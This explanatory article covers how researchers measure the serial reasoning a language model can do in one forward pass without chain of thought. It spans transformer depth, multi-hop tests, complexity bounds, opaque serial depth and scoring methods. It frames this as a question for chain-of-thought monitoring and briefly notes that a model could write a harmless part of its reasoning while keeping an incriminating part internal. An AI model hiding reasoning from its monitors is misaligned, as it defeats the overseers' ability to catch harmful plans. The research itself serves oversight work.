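# Measuring how much serial reasoning a language model can do in one forward pass, without chain of thought

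## What one forward pass does and what counts as a serial step

A large language model generates text by predicting the next small piece from everything written so far, adding it to the end, and repeating. Each prediction takes one forward pass, which is a single run of the input through the model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can use thousands of forward passes to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call that writing a chain of thought (CoT). Most models can also answer immediately, in which case any reasoning has to happen inside the model, without writing out intermediate steps.

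How much reasoning a model can do in one forward pass matters partly for oversight. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can catch a model planning something harmful by reading its chain of thought, and that this is most reliable on tasks too hard for the model to do without one. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down leaves less for people to read. This capacity also determines how far a model can look ahead when it must immediately name a chess move or choose the first word of an answer.

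### From a question to the first token of the answer

Given the question "What element has atomic number 86?", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called its embedding. These lists, one per position, then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what the layers do in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. GPT-3, the large model mentioned there for comparison, has 96 layers.

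A layer has two parts, attention followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for each earlier position, then copies in a weighted mix of the information there. Many attention heads do this in parallel. In the example, attention brings two facts to the last position, where the answer has to appear: the question is about an element, and the number is 86. The MLP is a small network that then transforms the information collected at each position, working on each one separately.

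Each part of a layer adds its output to the list of numbers at a position rather than replacing the list, so after forty layers the position holds the original embedding plus everything those layers added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and a result that one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

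After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. If the model has the right answer, "radon" or its first fragment gets the highest score, and the software prints it.

The order of computation limits what a model can do in one forward pass. Each layer processes all positions of the prompt in parallel, but the layers run one after another. Layer 40 can use results from layers 1 to 39, at its own position or an earlier one, but its output cannot reach those layers in the same pass. Suppose a model recalls a fact only at layer 70, and the weights that could use it are at layer 50. The fact arrives too late for those weights, so the model may fail on a question even though it has all the knowledge the question requires. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process in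 parallel but adds no layers.

The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues compared open-weight models and found that the serial depth of one forward pass roughly follows the number of layers. Looped transformers get more depth from the same layers by running them several times within one pass. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI has begun to use this technique in its Astra model.

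### Two lookups in a row

The question can also use a description in place of the number, as in this example from Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026): "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

A person has to find the age first and then the element. Each lookup is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. The bridge entity is 86, which links the two lookups but appears in neither the question nor the answer.

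If a model that must answer at once really does both hops, the second has to happen in a higher layer than the first. In an idealised route, attention gathers "age", "Tesla" and "died" at one position, and some layer there produces 86. Attention in a higher layer carries the 86 to the position where the model is working out the element, and a layer above that produces radon. Real models may well take messier routes, but any that do both hops still need this order. Researchers call it latent reasoning when a model computes intermediate steps without writing them down.

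A model can also answer "radon" by taking a shortcut, meaning it reaches the right answer without the intended steps. It might remember a page in its training data that happened to pair Tesla's age at death with the element, or it might make a lucky guess. From the outside, both look the same as reasoning. Greenblatt built his questions to make shortcuts unlikely. He combined facts that have little to do with each other, and he kept the possible answers varied enough that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

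### What writing changes

Most of the difficulty goes away if the model can write before it answers. It can write that Tesla died at 86, and each token of that sentence is added to the input, so the next pass can use it from the first layer. The model then only has to answer a one-hop question about element 86.

Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a working memory, and as the only route by which information can get from later layers back to earlier ones. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text at some point. Each written token buys another trip through the whole stack. In a 96-layer model an immediate answer has one pass of 96 layers, while fifty tokens of notes and then the answer make 51 passes, which allow a chain of up to 4,896 layers. (Software usually saves the intermediate results for earlier positions so as not to compute them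 again. That only saves time. A layer still sees nothing at those positions except what lower layers produced.)

The route carries little information, though. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries about 17 bits, while the residual stream at a single position can hold thousands of numbers. The token is all the model can send from its top layer back down, and people can read it too.

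Many current models write their reasoning in a part of the output that users never see. Each of these hidden tokens still starts another pass through the layers, so an answer counts as a no-CoT answer only if no reasoning tokens, visible or hidden, come before it. A no-CoT answer of several tokens also takes several passes, although the first token already determines most of the answer. One-word answers therefore make the cleanest tests.

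### Serial and parallel work

A task can involve a lot of work and still have little serial depth. For example, one person adding 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 makes seven additions in a row. Four people can instead add one pair each and get 4, 5, 14 and 8. Two of them then add those results in pairs to get 9 and 22, and one of them adds the last two to get 31. The group also makes seven additions, but in three rounds.

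*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the depth of a neural network in this way. Summing n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a thousand numbers need ten. According to the paper, a transformer does a vast amount of parallel work on a sequence of tokens but only a limited amount of serial work, unless it can write out a chain of thought.

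A chain of lookups is different. Suppose each locker in a row holds a slip with the number of another locker, and someone has to start at locker 1 and follow the slips eight times. Seven helpers can't speed this up if they wait to hear which locker comes next, because nobody knows that until the previous slip has been read.

One way round this is for the helpers to open all the lockers at once and note where two steps from each one lead. They can then use those notes to find where four steps lead, and then eight, which again takes three rounds. This works because there are few lockers and all of them are in front of the helpers. To use the same trick on the Tesla question, a model would need to have linked age at death to an element beforehand for every person it knows about. It is unlikely to have memorised such an association when the question pairs unrelated facts.

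The difference shows up in real models. Greenblatt asked for sums of two remembered numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Neither number depends on the other, so a model can recall both in parallel and then add them. He then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds another lookup after the addition. With the question repeated five times in the prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right and 7.3% of the elements. The two sets of questions draw on slightly different facts, but hardly different enough to explain a drop of that size.

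Greenblatt compared adding up N separate facts with following a chain of N hops. Models did better on the sums, but by less than he had expected. Even when a model can recall the facts in parallel, holding several numbers at once and adding them all correctly is also difficult.

### Lookahead as serial work

Choosing a chess move by looking ahead has the same structure as a chain of lookups. In a mate in two, White moves, Black replies, and White then gives checkmate whatever the reply was. This sequence has three plies (a ply is one move by one player). To verify that White's first move works, a player must check whether White has a mating move after every Black reply, and the answer for each reply depends on the board after it.

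With about 30 legal moves on each turn, there are some 27,000 lines of three plies, and a wide enough machine could examine them all in parallel. But it would have to judge the moves in stages, from last to first, because whether a Black reply saves the king depends on White's possible last moves, and the value of White's first move depends on how all the replies turn out. Each extra ply of lookahead adds a stage. A player with paper can write down the intermediate results, but a model that has to name its move immediately must fit every stage into one forward pass.

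Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the point in general form, citing a result from complexity theory about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve the planning problem for these processes, and the researchers infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. The result concerns the hardest cases as problems grow without bound, so it doesn't give the number of plies any actual model can look ahead. Nor does it exclude a model finding the right move by pattern recognition. A strong human player often sees a mate in two at a glance because the position resembles hundreds of others, and a model trained on a great many games may do the same. A correct move is therefore weak evidence of lookahead until the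 tester has ruled out pattern recognition.

### What studies report

The most direct measure is the number of hops a model can follow. In Greenblatt's tests without chain of thought, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions correctly, and every model he tried was at or near chance on four hops. Counting hops is an imperfect measure because some hops are harder than others. When he used only facts he thought were better known, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%.

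Other studies set the depth of each task in advance and report accuracy at each depth. A program can generate puzzles with exactly two, four or eight dependent updates, and a chess database can supply mates of exactly three or five plies. Accuracy falls as depth rises, and the curve shows the depth at which the model can no longer solve the tasks reliably. These tasks need little or no factual knowledge, which avoids the problem of obscure facts. But they are artificial, and a tester still has to check that deeper puzzles require more sequential steps.

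The third measure is human working time. A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model solves half the time without a chain of thought. Human time can also simply describe how hard a problem is. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier reached about 6 minutes at most. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

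Human time puts very different tasks on one scale, which hops and plies cannot do, but it doesn't distinguish serial work from parallel work. A student may spend 40 minutes on a long argument in which every line depends on the one before, or on a dozen separate cases that a transformer could check in parallel.

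## How the number of layers limits serial computation

Human working time mixes serial and parallel work. Computer scientists separate the two by describing a computation as a circuit, which is a network of simple gates without loops. A circuit's size is its total number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on its longest path. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so even a shallow circuit can do a large amount of work. But steps that each depend on the previous one have to lie along a single path, so the circuit's depth limits how many of them it can do. Several groups have therefore described the forward pass as a circuit and asked which problems need more depth than it has.

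### The TC0 bound

The best-known result concerns TC0, a class of problems in complexity theory. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it at every input length n, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. The circuits can use threshold gates, which take any number of bits and output 1 if at least k of them are 1. Such circuits can add n numbers, multiply, divide, and sort a list.

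In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one forward pass is in TC0, provided the transformer stores each intermediate number in about log n bits, where n is the number of tokens. This condition is fairly realistic, since models usually store numbers in 16 or 32 bits and their prompts are thousands of tokens long.

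The proof converts the transformer into a circuit layer by layer. If n is the prompt length, a number with c log n bits can take only n^c values, so any function of it fits in a lookup table of manageable size that a depth-3 circuit can read. Each layer needs one table to compare each pair of positions, an addition to turn the comparisons into attention weights, a second table to apply the weights, another addition to mix the information, and a third table for the MLP. If an addition takes depth a, one layer takes depth 9 + 2a, and d layers take 3 + (9 + 2a)d. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper, because n does not appear in this formula.

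Which problems the bound excludes depends on two conjectures. If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations. If TC0 is smaller even than L, the class of problems solvable with only a logarithmic amount of memory, no such transformer can always tell whether a path connects two points in a graph. Most complexity theorists believe both conjectures, but nobody has proved either.

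Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that the result is asymptotic. It applies to a fixed network as its inputs grow without limit, so an 80-layer model could give the right answer for every graph with a hundred points and fail only at some much larger size.

### Eight hops in three rounds

Some work that looks serial can be done in surprisingly few layers. In the row of lockers from earlier, let f(x) be the number on the slip in locker x. With the ten lockers below, eight hops from locker 1 lead to 4, 7, 2, 9, 5, 10, 3 and 8.

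| Locker x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop, f(x) | 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Two hops, f²(x) | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Four hops, f⁴(x) | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Eight hops, f⁸(x) | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

In the first round, a helper at every locker follows the slip to the next locker and notes the number there, which is f(f(x)), or f²(x). The slip in locker 1 leads to 4 and the slip in 4 leads to 7, so the note at locker 1 is 7. Every note now covers two hops. In the second round, the helpers follow the notes instead of the slips, which gives f⁴(x) = f²(f²(x)). The note at 1 leads to 7, where the note is 9, so the new note at 1 is 9. In the third round, they follow the four-hop notes to get f⁸(x) = f⁴(f⁴(x)). The note at 1 leads to 9, where the note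 is 8, the right answer.

This method is called pointer doubling. After r rounds it covers 2^r hops, so a thousand hops need ten rounds, and a hop count such as 13 can be split into 8 + 4 + 1. It takes a lot of parallel work, since the helpers write thirty notes to find one number.

Attention is well suited to such a round because the position for locker x can find the position its note points to and copy the note there. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied this in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* with a task they named k-hop induction heads. The input is a sequence of letters, and one hop means finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the final a last occurred in sixth place, and b follows it, so the one-hop answer is b. The most recent b before that b is in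 fourth place, and c follows it, so the two-hop answer is c.

They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops (the brackets mean rounding down). Under a standard conjecture about parallel computing, the required number of layers also has to grow with log k. They then trained small transformers on up to 16 hops. Models with four layers handled up to 4 hops, those with five handled up to 8, and those with six handled all 16, exactly matching the formula. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results of doubling.

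The six-layer model solves sixteen hops without taking sixteen serial steps, so the number of hops a model solves is not the same as the number of serial steps it takes.

The same method can apply to looking ahead in a graph. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead with k layers, so ten layers would look 129 steps ahead. But the construction allows each position to attend to every other, whereas a position in an ordinary language model can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

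Doubling is harder with remembered facts, because the model would need a note for every entity it knows. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that follows chains of 2k links that alternate between the prompt and the weights. It needs only log₂ k + 1 layers when k is a power of two. But if each link connects N entities, the main construction stores kN(3 + log₂ k) numbers at each position. For eight pairs of links and a million entities, that is 48 million numbers per position.

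Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, designed a task that blocks doubling altogether in ordinary language models. The task chains L functions, and nearly all of them need an extra value as well as the previous result. The extra values come after the functions, at the end of the prompt. Positions that hold the functions cannot attend to these values, so the model cannot compute two-step jumps there in advance. A model with L + 1 layers solves the task easily, while one with L layers must be wider for longer prompts. If all positions could attend to each other, about log L layers would be enough.

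This proof does not rely on an unproven conjecture, but the bound applies only to impractically long prompts. Even for one layer with a single attention head that handles 64 16-bit numbers, the prompt would need about 10^48 tokens. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) therefore treats the bound as conceptual motivation and does not use it to predict results. The bound also may not carry over to plain hops, where each lookup needs only the previous result. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes that as an open question.

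### Layers that grow with the input

The TC0 bound assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) finds that increasing the number of layers in proportion to log n, where n is the input length, is enough to exceed this bound on two important problems.

One such problem is deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. The transformer first records which pairs of points have a direct link. It then records which pairs are connected within two steps, by checking whether some third point links them, and continues with four steps, eight steps and so on. For n points this takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion.

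The construction also needs n³ blank tokens, which is about two million for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion. For a large model, the parallel work becomes impossible long before n reaches the limit set by the number of layers.

The other problem is recognising regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check while reading from left to right. For an input of n symbols, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, so 32 layers can handle up to 64 symbols and 80 layers up to about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models on a hard case, a running product of permutations, and found that they needed 4.8 more layers each time the length doubled, which is close to the theoretical 4.

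More width is a poor substitute for more depth, because a model with fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a power of n. A fixed-depth model that writes only about log n tokens of reasoning also stays within TC0, so under the usual conjectures, adding log n layers lets a model solve problems that writing log n tokens does not. In practice, though, a model can write thousands of tokens, while most models have the same number of layers for every question. If another standard conjecture holds, even depth that grows as log n is not enough to solve all systems of linear equations.

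### Opaque serial depth

Korbak and colleagues argue that where doubling does not help, a long enough chain of steps has to pass through written text. They add that models learn from human writing and so tend to use words in their usual sense, which lets people follow the reasoning. They call the combination the externalized reasoning property.

The property guarantees only that some of the reasoning is written down, so a model could write down a harmless part and keep an incriminating part inside its layers. The argument also doesn't establish how long a chain of reasoning must be before the model has to write any of it down.

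Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a measure they call opaque serial depth, which is the depth of the longest computation between two interpretable points without passing through another. Whoever applies the measure has to choose which points count as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens, so the longest computation between them is a single forward pass.

The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, an enormous table of all possible inputs and answers would also qualify, and could make a deep computation look shallow.

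Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute an upper bound on its depth from the operations the network performs. Each gate may combine two numbers or transform one. For a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output, the bound is 9. The first hidden layer adds 2 to the depth, because it multiplies the input by its weights and then applies a simple function to each result. The second adds 4, because it multiplies, sums four numbers in two rounds, and applies the function again. The output adds 3, because it multiplies and then sums four numbers in two rounds.

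Counting by hand in this way, they obtained upper bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum input length. The bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, and doubling the input length adds only 20 to the larger figure. These figures count serial arithmetic operations, not reasoning steps. Multiplying two lists of 4,096 numbers item by item and adding up the results takes 13 such operations.

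Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates serial depth in seconds, though its figures are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the MLPs in a layer. The program gave a serial depth of 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, although both use a similar number of parameters per token. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less serial depth than ordinary ones.

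However, the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, which may explain much of the difference. The figures are also for different input lengths, 512 tokens for the mixture-of-experts model and the maximum length for Gemma, but this matters little because cutting Gemma's input to 512 tokens would lower its hand-counted depth by only 128.

The measure is more informative for models that carry information between steps without writing text. Suppose a model feeds the numbers from its top layer directly back to its bottom layer instead of writing a token, and nobody can interpret those numbers. Each such step adds the depth of another full pass. A thousand steps would raise the upper bound for the largest Gemma 3 model from under 12,000 to more than 11 million.

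### A ceiling on accuracy without written reasoning

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, derive a limit on accuracy from the TC0 bound. They define the ceiling of a task as the highest average accuracy over its inputs that any circuit of a given fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. A transformer that runs a fixed number of passes is such a circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling.

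Their main theorem applies this to a model that has already written out its reasoning. If someone replaces the chain of thought with text that does not depend on its content, such as irrelevant filler tokens or a copy of the question, the accuracy of the model's answers cannot exceed the ceiling, regardless of how it was trained.

In the central example, the model is given a sequence of n shuffles of five objects and must name their combined effect. Each shuffle is one of the 60 that amount to an even number of swaps, so their combined effect is too. For random sequences, the highest possible accuracy falls to 1 in 60 as n grows, which is no better than guessing. This result assumes log n bits of precision, a fixed number of layers and the unproved conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class of problems for circuits of logarithmic depth. He and colleagues also give a version that needs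 no conjecture, for models that store each number in a constant number of bits. The hard task in that version is to tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

Some methods train a model to internalise its chain of thought by first having it write out its steps, then removing them until it answers immediately. The model then makes a single pass, so the same theoretical limit on serial computation applies as for any other answer without chain of thought. Adding a fixed number of latent steps does not raise this limit either. Training a model to internalise its steps can still help a great deal if it started far below the limit.

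### Why the bounds say little about particular models

A task that is hard in theory can be easy on nearly all the inputs that occur. He and colleagues illustrate this with sequences of shuffles in which almost always no more than three shuffles change anything. If the conjecture holds, no shallow circuit gets every possible sequence right. But a shallow circuit could still reach close to 100% accuracy on these sequences by picking out the few shuffles that matter and combining them.

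Training may also fail to find a solution that the model's layers can represent. About log k layers can represent the answer to the task Wang and colleagues studied, but they proved that a broad class of learning methods, often used as a stand-in for gradient descent, needs an amount of data or computation exponential in k to learn their chains from the hardest examples alone. When the training data also includes shorter chains, gradient descent learns the task with data and computation that grow only polynomially in k. What a model can do in one pass therefore depends on its training examples as well as its layers.

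He and colleagues found a similar gap in their own experiments. On a variant of the shuffling task where 100% accuracy was possible, small transformers without a chain of thought reached only 25% at 128 steps. They narrowed the 60 possible answers to four and guessed among those.

General-purpose models fail on much shorter sequences. He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models the shuffling task as a series of rotations of an object, and listed the effect of each rotation in the prompt. Without a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right, even with four rotations. The researchers present this as agreement with their theory, but the models did just as badly on two comparison tasks with a ceiling of 100%, so the ceiling cannot explain those failures. An eight-layer transformer trained specifically on shuffles kept track of about 110 of them in one pass.

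Nobody knows where this limit lies for ordinary benchmarks. When He and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with filler on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. The largest model did best.

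## How to get and score an answer without written reasoning

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question, even when nobody asks for it. To measure what a model can do in one forward pass, evaluators have to suppress that reasoning, confirm that none slipped through, and then score the answer. Small choices in these steps can change the result a lot. In one case, a bug in a scoring program cut a model's measured accuracy from 62% to 16%.

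### Making the model answer at once

The simplest step is to tell the model to give only its answer. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) told models to answer mathematics problems immediately with a number and nothing else. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 test of the OpenAI model, used a stricter instruction that ended, "Emit the final answer as the very first token of your reply and stop."

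Examples with answers help the model follow the instruction to answer without reasoning. Greenblatt put ten other problems before each question, formatted as earlier turns of the conversation in which the model had replied with only a number. The model tends to continue this pattern, although the examples give no hint of how to solve anything.

The tester can also write the beginning of the model's reply (prefilling). If the reply already starts with "Answer:", the natural next token is the answer. This requires an interface that lets users write part of the model's turn, as Anthropic's did for the models Greenblatt tested in December 2025. For other companies' models, he put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead, which is weaker because the model can still begin its reply with something else.

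Another option is to cap the reply's length. A cap leaves no room for a long chain of thought, but it doesn't stop a model from starting one. A reply that opens with "To solve this, we need" runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer.

If a model can reason in a hidden part of its output, the tester also has to suppress that reasoning. Many such models have a reasoning-effort setting, which the tester sets to none or to the lowest level available. The Astra test used "low" and relied on the instruction to prevent any remaining hidden reasoning. The model could easily have reasoned anyway, so the tester also has to check how many hidden reasoning tokens each reply used. In a follow-up set of 71,000 Astra replies, the number was zero every time. Testers can inspect every token from an open-weight model, but they can't see a closed model's hidden text and depend on the provider to count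 it correctly.

If a reply did use hidden reasoning, the tester should discard it or ask again.

It is less clear how to score replies without a readable answer. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 50 wrongly, and the other 10 replies contain no usable answer. Its accuracy is 40% if those 10 count as wrong and 44% if the tester drops them. Dropping them can overstate the model's accuracy, since it may be more likely to ramble on questions it can't answer. But if the grading software is at fault, counting them as wrong can understate it. In the Astra test, seven of 131 replies on a task about writing shell commands had unreadable grader output. Astra scored 85% on the other 124. Its accuracy on all 131 could have been anywhere from about 80%, if the seven were all wrong, to about 86%, if they were all correct.

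### Answers longer than one token

After all these steps, an answer of m tokens still takes m forward passes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* acknowledges this limitation of its own method, which relies mainly on capping answer length. The smallest model in the study has 28 layers, so a 32-token answer could in principle contain a chain of computation 896 layers long.

The caps are meant to stop the model from writing out its working. They do this fairly well for most questions, because an answer like "72" contains little that a later forward pass could use. But 32 tokens are enough to write "48 / 2 = 24, 48 + 24 = 72", which is a short chain of thought, so a tester who relies on a cap should also check the replies for written working.

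The study gave three open models 800 questions from each of four tests. GSM8K contains school word problems that take two to eight steps, MATH contains competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions. The models also had to write 164 short Python functions for a fifth test, HumanEval. They could write up to 2,048 tokens with chain of thought, but only 32 without it, or 64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without chain of thought, then with it.

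| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written reasoning added 54 to 68 percentage points on the two mathematics tests and less than 5 on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The high scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge also show that a 32-token cap leaves enough room to state an answer, so the cap alone cannot explain the poor mathematics results. HumanEval does not isolate what a model can do in a single pass, because a program can store intermediate results in its variables. The paper treats it as a comparison between writing code directly and explaining first, and does not explain why the smallest model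 scored 29 points lower with the explanation.

The number of steps in a problem matters too. On GSM8K, the largest model's accuracy without chain of thought was 54% on both one-step problems and those with two or three steps. It fell to 18% with four to six steps and to 7% with seven or more, although only 14 problems were that long. With chain of thought, it stayed above 91% at every length. A limit on serial computation would produce this pattern, but so could the extra text and arithmetic in longer problems. The study also cannot separate the benefit of writing down intermediate results from the benefit of doing more computation.

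Scoring errors can easily distort such comparisons, as two in early drafts did. The program for multiple-choice questions took the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the model's answer. When a model reasoned through the options one by one, that letter was usually A. The first draft therefore reported that chain of thought hurts performance on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The effect disappeared once the program looked for the final answer. On HumanEval, the program left formatting markers in the code, which made correct functions crash and lowered the score from 62% to 16%. The corrected paper's breakdown of HumanEval by depth still adds up to the old 16%, so only its two mathematics breakdowns are usable.

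### Reading the answer from a single pass

With an open-weight model, the tester can read the answer from the token scores without having the model write anything. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, studied what models would answer if their reasoning were interrupted. They kept the first part of a reasoning text, added the words and markers that normally end the reasoning, and ran one forward pass. They took the option letter whose token scored highest as the answer. If the tester keeps none of the reasoning, this method gives a no-CoT answer from a single pass.

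On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B got 50.4% right with no written reasoning. It got 60.0% with up to 512 tokens of reasoning and 76.6% with up to 8,192.

A forced answer might differ from what the model would have said on its own, so Carlon and colleagues checked the method. When they applied it to finished reasoning, it produced the model's actual answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases. They also replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. Reasoning from a different question lowered accuracy by about 18 points in both models they tested, and shuffled or random tokens lowered it less. The forced answers therefore depended on the content of the reasoning for that question, not only on the presence of extra text.

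Another check tested whether the method could find an answer stated in the reasoning without scoring above chance when the answer was missing. It used 96 four-option questions that contained no information about the answer, along with scripted reasoning that stated the answer either at the start or only after 64 tokens. When both versions were cut at 64 tokens, accuracy was 100% with the early statement and 25%, exactly chance, with the late one. At 512 tokens, both reached 100%.

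Comparing only the option letters ignores the possibility that the model was about to write something else. Carlon and colleagues therefore repeated their main comparisons with short written answers of up to 16 tokens, counted malformed answers as wrong, and got similar results. Their checks are strongest when the reasoning has already reached an answer. Without reasoning, there is no finished answer to compare against, so a low score could still mean that the model has not given its best immediate answer.

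### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. To remove this advantage, testers use

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

After correcting for guessing, 55% accuracy on four-option questions becomes (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.40. The formula assumes the model either solves a question or guesses at random. If it solves 40 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 60, it gets 15 of those right on average, for a total of 55.

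The correction for guessing is larger when a question has fewer options. A score of 55% becomes 10% on yes-or-no questions and 50% on questions with ten options. When the answer could be almost any number, chance is close to zero and the correction changes little. The Astra test applied this correction before estimating a no-CoT time horizon. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the correction lowers Astra's score from 89% to about 85%.

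The correction is accurate only if a model that doesn't know the answer guesses at random among all the options. A model that can rule out two of four options guesses right half the time, so its corrected score includes credit for answers it doesn't know. If one answer is correct more often than the others, always giving that answer beats random guessing, so the frequency of the most common answer is a better value for chance.

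### What makes a score too high

The most obvious problem is that the model may have memorised the answers. Greenblatt found signs of this in Claude Opus 4.5, which immediately solved 80% to 90% of the problems in MATH and in two well-known American competitions, the AMC and AIME. The stronger sign was that its success had no relation to how hard the problems were, since a model that works problems out should do worse on the hard ones.

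Greenblatt put together 907 problems, mostly from a middle-school competition and lesser-known Hungarian contests. About 40 came from a competition held after Opus 4.5's training data ended. Opus 4.5 scored 45% on the full set, and its accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder. Greenblatt thinks most of the problems are probably in the training data, but usually not next to their answers.

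Another check for memorised answers is to change the names and numbers in a problem but keep its structure. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* did this with GSM-Symbolic, a rewritten version of GSM8K. The accuracy gap between answering with and without chain of thought remained at 60 to 65 points for all three models, so memorised answers do not account for it. Memorisation may still have helped a little, because the largest model's accuracy without chain of thought fell from 39.9% on GSM8K to 30.4% on GSM-Symbolic, but fell only 3.6 points with it. The paper did not repeat this check on MATH.

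Shortcuts also raise scores, and correcting for chance does not remove their effect. The same paper cites a 2018 study by Gururangan and colleagues that examined SNLI, a test in which a system must decide how a second sentence relates to a first. A program that saw only the second sentence got 67% right, which would be about 50% after correcting for chance, since there are three possible answers. Hiding part of the input is a good general check, because a model that still does well cannot be doing the intended reasoning. For chained facts, Greenblatt's method of pairing unrelated facts serves the same purpose.

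Hidden reasoning tokens, working written inside the answer, and the removal of unreadable replies also push the estimate up.

### What makes a score too low

A model that learned to reason at length before every hard answer may have had no practice at answering immediately, so it can do badly when it has to, even if its layers could find the answer. The wording of the prompt then affects the result. The testers gave Astra a different instruction from the one they had used on other models because it worked better at getting immediate answers. They doubted that this harmed the analysis, but it does make Astra's results less directly comparable with those of the other models.

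To check for this problem, a tester can try several prompts to see whether the score changes, and include easy questions to confirm that the model can handle the format. Astra got 100% on a set of simple arithmetic problems, so the format did not lower its score there. Extra tokens before the answer can also affect the score, since some models do better when the question is repeated.

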